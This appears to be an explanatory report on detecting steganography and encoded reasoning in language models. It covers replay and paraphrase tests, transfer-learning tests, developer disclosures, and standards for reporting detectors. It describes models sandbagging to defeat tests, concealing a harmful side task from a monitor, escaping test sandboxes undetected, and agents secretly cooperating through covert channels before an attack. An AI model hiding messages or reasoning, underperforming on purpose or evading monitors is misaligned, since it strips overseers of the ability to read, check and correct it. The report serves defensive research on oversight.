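One advantage of depending on a task is that the test can detect short messages that matter. Statistical detectors have the most trouble with short messages, because a single bit barely changes a text. But if that bit tells the receiver whether to approve a payment, it can produce a large gap. A long hidden message about nothing important may produce no gap, but missing it would matter much less.

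A sentinel from the same model family is likely to be similar in ability, but it may also recognise the code, as copies of Gemini did with the patterns that other copies chose for themselves, and the gap would then be too small. A sentinel from another family is less likely to recognise the code, but it may be better or worse at the task for unrelated reasons. It might also fail to follow jargon that nobody meant to hide.

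Anwar and colleagues recommend trying several sentinels with different abilities. A gap that persists with very capable sentinels is stronger evidence of a code. If the aim is to keep reasoning readable by human overseers, a developer could also use people, or models with roughly human reading ability, as sentinels.

A model might defeat the test by sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly when it reads its own reasoning back. This would lower its gain and close the gap. Anwar and colleagues think this would be difficult because ignoring the text completely would look odd. The model would have to do about as well as the sentinel, whose identity the tester can keep secret. This is a reasonable argument against crude sandbagging, but it is less reassuring if the model can recognise when it is being tested and accurately guess how well another model would do.

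### Finding a reader who knows an unknown code

A tester can measure the gap without breaking the code, as long as they have a reader that can use the code. For encoded reasoning, that reader is the model that wrote the text. The tester can give the reasoning back to the model, require an immediate answer and compare the model's gain with a sentinel's.

The same approach can work for messages between agents. A developer who suspects that one agent is hiding messages for another can intercept a message and replay it to the second agent. That agent may also need its earlier instructions and memory, since the code may depend on them. The sentinel should then receive the same background, except for anything that explains the code.

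The approach doesn't help against someone who hides messages with a separate program and a secret key. Only the intended recipient has the key, so a language model given the text will gain nothing from the hidden message. The approach also fails against a model that an attacker has altered to leak passwords in its public answers, unless the model can also decode them. In both cases, the investigator would need the recipient's key or software, and could usually use that to check for a hidden message directly.

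Even the model that wrote a text may be poor at decoding it. In the loan test, the trained model adjusted its summaries to the applicant's nationality but could not recover the nationality from them when asked. Anwar and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to encode information can differ from its ability to decode it. A low score for the receiver could therefore mean that the text is clean or that the tester used the wrong prompt. Fine-tuning the readers or taking the best of several answers could reduce this problem.

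### Training a model on paraphrased reasoning

Anthropic uses a different test, which compares the effect of two versions of the same reasoning on models in training. Fabien Roger introduced it in 2025 in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do*. ("Scratchpad" is another word for written reasoning.)

Roger had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase 10,000 pieces of mathematical reasoning from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all of which led to correct answers. He then trained one copy of the base model (the model before it learns to reason this way) on the originals and another on the paraphrases. The two copies had very similar accuracy on a set of mathematics problems. If the originals had contained useful information in details such as the choice between bullets and numbers, paraphrasing should have removed much of it and made the second copy less accurate.

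The comparison would mean little if the model could solve the problems equally well without written reasoning. Roger checked this by training one version of the base model with empty reasoning and another to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. Both did poorly, so the content of the reasoning mattered.

Roger found in early trials that paraphrasing the reasoning while the model is working distracts it, so a fall in accuracy may not be a sign of a hidden message. Asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, without any paraphrasing, lowered accuracy by 7%. Training the model on the paraphrases instead gives it a chance to get used to the new style.

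The test can still be wrong in both directions, as Roger and Anwar and colleagues explain. It can miss encoded reasoning for two main reasons:

- The code may survive paraphrasing. If a paraphrase destroys only a fifth of the hidden information, for example, a one-point drop in accuracy could mean that the hidden reasoning is worth about five points.
- The base model may not learn the code from the examples. It would then get no benefit from the hidden information in the originals, and the two copies would score about the same.

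The second problem looks serious, because the models that Schulz and colleagues trained often failed to learn hidden reasoning even from finished examples.

The test can also give false alarms, because the paraphrasing model may leave out ordinary steps that the reasoning needs or write in a style that is harder for the base model to learn. In Roger's tests, results were slightly worse when the paraphrasing model rewrote the text in separate chunks, which made the style less consistent. A small drop is therefore hard to interpret. Finding no drop is evidence mainly against simple codes that depend on exact wording.

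Anthropic published a more recent result in April 2026, in its documentation for Claude Mythos Preview. Claude Sonnet 4 paraphrased 9,000 pieces of mathematical reasoning, and the two trained copies again performed very similarly. Anthropic concluded that people can probably understand most of the information the model uses from its reasoning on mathematics tasks.

The conclusion covers only mathematics done without tools such as web search, and the reasoning came from an earlier version of the model. Anthropic explains that the test takes considerable resources and that most of the reinforcement learning was already complete by then. It expects encoded reasoning to emerge gradually, if at all. This seems plausible, but the private code in the loan experiment appeared only after much more training, so the final part of training is worth testing too.

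Anthropic also warns that a model can keep important information out of its reasoning without encoding anything. In another test, Mythos Preview was told to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. It succeeded in about 4–5% of attempts when the monitor could read its reasoning, more than any earlier model. At high reasoning effort, its advantage came from not mentioning the side task, which a paraphrasing test could not have detected.

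### Testing for the ability to hide reasoning

Anthropic's test looks for hidden information that a model has already used. In *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects* (4 December 2026), Shiromani and colleagues try to find out whether a model is capable of hidden reasoning at all. They argue that knowing this would help developers judge how safe a model is.

Transfer learning means that training on one task affects how well a model performs or learns another. A violinist usually learns the viola faster than a beginner does, so a teacher could guess from a pupil's progress that they had played something similar. In principle, how a model responds to training can likewise be evidence of skills it already has.

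One difficulty with this kind of inference is that a generally capable model may learn a skill quickly without having had it beforehand. Ruling this out requires a comparable model known to lack the skill, which may be almost as hard to find as reasoning known to be clean.

The two tests could give different results for the same model and both be correct. A model that can hide its reasoning but has never done so should pass Anthropic's test, while a good test of ability should flag it. Developers can use the first result to judge how far to trust reasoning the model has already written. The second is more useful for judging what might happen if training or instructions gave the model a reason to hide something.

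A test of whether a model can use hidden notes may also go out of date quickly. In work by Schulz and colleagues, one large model learned to use them in a short training run, so a developer would have to repeat the test after further training.

Both approaches require training the model, so outsiders can use them only on open models or with a developer's help. Shiromani and colleagues have released their code and results, which should make their work easier to check than Anthropic's internal tests, but their work is too new for anyone to have had much time to replicate it.

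### What the leading developers publish

In April 2026, Anwar and colleagues wrote that Anthropic was the only leading developer to have publicly reported tests meant to rule out encoded reasoning. Anthropic seems to have given these tests less prominence since then. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, lists several other tests of how well monitors can follow the model's reasoning, but its table of contents has no section on encoded reasoning. The table of contents of the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, has no such section either.

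The June document describes Mythos 5's reasoning as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, with more jargon.

OpenAI has instead measured how well models control their written reasoning and how much they can do without it. Its March 2026 paper, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, introduced CoT-Control, a test of that control. In its November study, OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

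These measurements help estimate how easily a model could evade a monitor, but they don't test whether its reasoning contains hidden information. A model with little deliberate control over its reasoning might still pick up a code during training, as the models in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* did.

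## The case for building detection tools now

Developers publish few tests for hidden messages, and several groups of researchers want better tools before such messages do any damage. Their argument has six steps:

1. Text can carry hidden messages.
2. Models are getting better at hiding them.
3. People oversee AI systems largely by reading what the systems write.
4. Present detectors cover only a narrow range of hidden messages.
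5. Better tools will take time to build and test.
6. Work on them should therefore start before anyone sees harm.

Several publications each make part of this argument. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, AISI and other organizations, called for more research on monitoring written reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the ability to read a model's reasoning as fragile and suggests that a developer might give up a small gain in capability to keep it. Shiromani and colleagues argue that hidden reasoning would fundamentally undermine one of the most effective ways of catching harmful actions. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues make the most general argument in *Loss of Oversight*, a report that AISI published in May 2026. They argue that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless developers intervene.

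### How well the premises hold up

Proofs and working programs show that hidden messages are possible. There is good evidence that models are getting better at passing them, and weaker evidence that models are getting better at hiding their own reasoning. In 2025, *How dangerous is encoded reasoning* described every published attempt to elicit encoded reasoning as rudimentary or limited to one bit. By late 2026, copies of Gemini-3.5-Flash recovered 89% of the phrases they sent each other, although many of those phrases were plainly visible in the text. Schulz and colleagues report that training pressures found in real development, such as reinforcement learning against a monitor, have already produced both hidden messaging and openly illegible reasoning. But they also found that a model can learn both without learning to hide its reasoning in innocent-looking text.

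Oversight depends heavily on readable text. AISI says it is typical for one advanced model to monitor another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning it writes to plan them. Monitoring actions alone is a poor substitute. 凤凰网科技 reports that a model code-named DERWENT, whose developer AISI did not disclose, escaped the weakest test sandbox without triggering an alarm in 32% of the attempts it carried out. That rate is lower than Claude Mythos 5.2's but more than twice that of earlier models. Readable reasoning is only one of several safeguards, however. OpenAI also relies on safety training, tests of behaviour and code review by agents, so a hidden message would not defeat every safeguard at once.

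Results on unfamiliar text and synonym codes show that current detectors are narrow. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns more broadly that many techniques for monitoring AI are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

There is less evidence about how long better tools would take to build. Models altered to leak secrets give one rough indication. Researchers published such a model in 2025, about a year later others reported probes that detect it, and by June 2026 there were models trained to evade those probes. Writing the software may be quick, since two people produced StegoGuard-LM. Collecting enough clean text to establish a very low false positive rate, and repeating the tests as models change, probably takes longer.

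Even if all these premises are true, they don't show that work must start before harm appears. Developers often fix a problem after the first incident, which is reasonable if they notice the incident, but with hidden messages they might not. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* similarly argues that developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight in general depends on, so some oversight could be lost unnoticed. Starting late also loses evidence, because a developer who wants to know whether a model's reasoning has changed needs records of its earlier reasoning and can't collect them afterwards.

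### What the expert interviews add

*Loss of Oversight* identifies more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. Taylor and colleagues based the list on a literature review, their own analysis, and interviews with 25 experts from leading developers, government, academia and non-governmental organizations.

The report rates how likely each problem is. "Likely", for example, means a 55–75% chance that the problem reaches the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research. Individual interviewees may not share these ratings.

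Its main conclusion depends on combining many uncertain threats. If there were twenty independent threats, each with a 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be about 88%. Real threats are related, which would change the figure, but the reasoning is sound. This reasoning supports investing in oversight as a whole much more strongly than investing against any single threat, which in this example would still have only a 10% chance.

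Two of the expert disagreements that AISI gives as examples affect how useful a detector would be, though none of the examples is about hidden codes.

In latent reasoning, a model reasons entirely in its internal state and writes nothing down. Experts disagreed about whether models built this way will replace those that reason in text. If they do, UK AISI expects one of the strongest current sources of oversight to disappear, and detectors for encoded reasoning would have little left to examine.

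The other question is whether developers can prevent harm by monitoring actions and blocking or reversing suspicious ones. If they can, what a model hides in its reasoning matters less. According to Jordan Taylor, the report's lead author, its position is that action monitoring provides a minimum level of oversight but is not enough on its own.

The experts also disagreed about whether models will use concepts that people don't have, which could make it harder to translate a model's internal activity into words. They were divided too on whether tests that tempt a model to misbehave provide meaningful evidence, and whether training a model to be open with its overseers carries over to real use.

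Interviews are weaker evidence than measurements, and people who work on oversight may worry about it more than others do. But the weakening that Taylor and colleagues measured in December supports some of the report's expectations. The same team made both the forecast and the measurements, so an independent check would be more convincing.

The report is also less alarming about the present than its title suggests. Taylor personally considers today's oversight "pretty decent", because developers can usually catch a model that deliberately does something bad. The summary's research priorities are training for honesty, methods that examine a model's internal activity, better control of actions, and tests that models can't game. They don't include text detectors for hidden messages.

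### Objections and replies

Nobody has confirmed a harmful case of a model hiding messages in fluent prose. On the forum LessWrong, artkpv collected examples of suspicious reasoning and concluded that there was no good, genuine and dangerous demonstration of steganographic reasoning. But agents have used other covert channels to help them do harm. In *AISN #79*, Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) describe how OpenAI's agents secretly cooperated before the attack on Hugging Face, after which members of Congress demanded urgent action. Investigators could read those messages once they had found them, so the attack supports watching where agents communicate more than it supports decoding their prose.

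Whether to wait for a confirmed case before building a detector depends on how the possible harm compares with the cost of building one. Suppose a detector takes two years to build, and there is a 10% chance that hidden messages will cause serious harm in that time. Starting now is worthwhile if the harm the detector would prevent is more than ten times its cost. If the detector has only a 50% chance of working on the codes that future models use, the harm must be more than twenty times the cost. The harm could easily be that large for a leading developer, but probably not for a small company that uses a chatbot to write product descriptions.

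A text detector cannot find messages hidden with a perfectly secure scheme, but such a scheme normally needs a separate program to choose the tokens, and no experiment has shown a model carrying one out unaided. A company that runs its own models can also look for the program by fixing the random numbers used for sampling in advance, generating some responses again and checking that the same tokens come out. A program that chose tokens to match a message would usually produce different ones. Small differences between computers would cause some mismatches, and the check would miss a model that hid messages by shifting its own probabilities.

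False alarms could overwhelm reviewers wherever hidden messages are rare, which is a good reason not to send every alarm from a live text detector to a person. False alarms matter much less when testing a whole model. A laboratory that tests 20 versions of a model a year, with a 5% false positive rate, can expect about one false alarm a year and can investigate it thoroughly.

Restricting the format of a message may be better than searching it for hidden content. A 200-token report in free prose, with about one bit of entropy per token, could hide up to about 200 bits. A form with three fields and four options in each can carry only six bits. For routine messages between agents, a form is cheaper and more reliable than any detector. Forms are less suitable for written reasoning, which is useful because the model can write whatever the problem requires. Agents may also find other channels,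 as OpenAI's did when the company had meant to isolate them, so an operator still needs some way to check that the restrictions worked.

Publishing detectors and test sets could help people who want to hide messages, or give models examples to learn from. Dimgba and Williams released their encoders, evaluation code and fixed attack policies, but excluded tools for discovering new hiding strategies or attacking live systems. They acknowledge that this cannot prevent misuse. But if everything is kept secret, outsiders can't check the error rates. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method and some of the test material, while an independent body keeps other encoders private and uses them to score detectors that developers submit.

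The most serious objection is that the effort would be better spent on reasoning that models never write down. GPT-6 Astra can already solve fairly long problems this way, and an overseer would learn nothing about how from even a perfect text detector. Redwood Research (2026) is concerned about architectures that let models reason through many internal steps, or let agents exchange internal activations instead of text. It wants companies to report regularly, with outside verification, how far their architectures allow this.

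This is a strong argument against spending heavily on classifiers for written reasoning, but a weaker one against other tools. Probes and translations of internal activity might reveal unwritten reasoning as well as hidden messages. And as long as agents communicate in text, a model that reasons only internally must still write something to pass a secret to another agent.

### Four users with different needs

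The most suitable tool depends on what its user can examine.

| User | Access | Most suitable tests |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory training a model | Weights, activations, written reasoning and earlier versions of the model | Replaying reasoning to the model and to a comparable reader, training on paraphrases, probes |
| Organization running downloaded weights | Weights, activations and its own traffic, but usually not the training data | Probes that compare the model with the original |
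| Operator of many agents | Messages and tool logs, often without the weights | Replaying messages to the receiving agent, judging senders over many messages |
| Academic researcher | Open models and public test sets, but little real traffic | Benchmarks, new encoders, replication |

A laboratory has the best access but can easily spoil its own tests. If it penalises a model whenever a probe finds a hidden message, the model may learn to evade the probe. Taylor recommends keeping the most informative sources of evidence out of training, and choosing ones that are unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the sources used in training. For instance, a laboratory could use a probe during training and save the replay test for checking the result. It should also retrain its probes from time to time. Taylor suggests studying whether reinforcement learning changes a model's internal concepts enough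 to make such methods harder to use.

A bank or hospital that runs a downloaded model mainly needs to know whether someone has altered the model to leak data. Simple precautions may help more than a detector. The organization can download the model directly from the original developer, do its own fine-tuning and keep passwords out of prompts. If it has to use a version that a stranger fine-tuned, it can compare that version with the original using probes.

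Someone operating hundreds of agents may have plenty of logs and still not know what happened. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the planning behind a decision can be spread over many agents, so no single log contains all of it. Monitoring could even make matters worse, because agents may come under pressure to use secret codes if the overseer's rules conflict with their goals. An operator should therefore avoid rewarding agents simply for raising no alarms.

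The operator can also test for a covert channel without knowing where it is, for example by giving one agent a made-up figure that a second agent has no legitimate way to learn, then checking whether the second agent uses it. If it does, the figure got through, whether in prose, a web address or shared hardware. The test misses channels that the agents don't use for that figure, but it should produce few false alarms if the figure is hard to guess.

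Academic researchers usually can't study the private reasoning of the strongest models or measure false alarms on real traffic. They are better placed to build new encoders, try to break published detectors and repeat other people's experiments.

### What a detector's test report should contain

A single score can make a weak detector look strong. The StegoGuard-LM detector had an F1 score of 0.893, but Dimgba and Williams point out that flagging every text would have scored 0.857, because three quarters of the test texts carried a message. A useful report on a detector needs at least six kinds of result.

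The first is a separate score for each channel, which can show where more training is unlikely to help. When Dimgba and Williams trained a detector only on synonym messages, its AUROC was 0.74, almost the same as the general detector's 0.73. The two figures come from slightly different sets of texts, but they suggest that these messages are hard to detect with the chosen features, however the detector is trained.

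A report also needs to give the false positive rate at the threshold used and the number of independent clean texts used to measure it. Dimgba and Williams had 384 records of clean text in their experiment with an adapting attacker, but these came from only 48 answers, each used eight times. They rightly warn against treating the repeats as independent. The clean texts should come from the same models as the stegotexts and include harmless text that looks suspicious, such as Persian spelling, technical jargon or a programming answer that contains Base64.

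Developers should test each detector on encoders it did not see in training. Dimgba and Williams held out each topic in turn, and developers could do the same with encoders, for example by training a detector on token-rank encoders and testing it on synonym encoders. A detector that fails this test may still be useful against known codes, but its users should know about this limit.

Adaptive tests let the attacker respond to the defence. Reports of these tests should state what the attacker could change, because many attempts mean little if there are few options. In the StegoGuard-LM experiment, 28 of the 48 answers had only one workable synonym version, so an attacker who used only synonyms had no alternative to try in those answers.

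Developers of a tool that rewrites text should measure how much it harms clean text, both on average and in the worst cases. People need to check some examples and run any code, because similarity scores are not enough. Dimgba and Williams also recommend measuring delays and computing requirements, though they measured neither.

Finally, encoding and decoding need separate scores, because otherwise a defence can get credit for messages that were never readable. Dimgba and Williams planned 480 texts with hidden messages and left out 57 because the encoder had no usable place for the message or could not produce a valid text. After rewriting, they counted complete messages, correct bits and returned bits separately. In the last round of the adaptive experiment, the token-rank decoder returned an average of 6 to 12 bits per text, depending on the conditions, but recovered no complete messages.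 Counting only the returned bits might have suggested that a good deal of information was getting through.

### Existing tools and their gaps

Several research tools cover parts of the problem.

| Tool | What it tests | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| StegoGuard-LM | Outgoing text, before and after rewriting | No encoders unseen in training, no human review of rewrites |
| Checking program by Tailor and colleagues | Whether a known phrase is in a text | Needs the phrase and finds only listed patterns |
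| Probes for leaking models | Activations of an altered model | Unknown false alarm rate on harmlessly fine-tuned models |
| Steganographic gap | How much a text helps two different readers | Needs a suitable task and readers of similar ability |
| Anthropic's paraphrase test | Reasoning a model has already written | Expensive, and can miss codes that survive paraphrasing |
| Transfer-learning test by Shiromani and colleagues | Whether a model is able to hide its reasoning | Very new, and needs access to training |
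| StegoBench | Whether fine-tuning can teach known hiding schemes | Tests hiding more than detection |

StegoGuard-LM comes closest to providing all six kinds of result, but on a small scale. None of the tools is ready for a hospital or a small company to install and rely on.

Large developers could fill an important gap fairly cheaply by estimating how often existing detectors raise false alarms on real traffic. They would run the detectors on stored customer traffic and publish the alarm rate. They wouldn't need to know which texts were clean, because if hidden messages are rare, nearly all the alarms will be false and the alarm rate will be close to the false positive rate. They also wouldn't need to release any customer's text.
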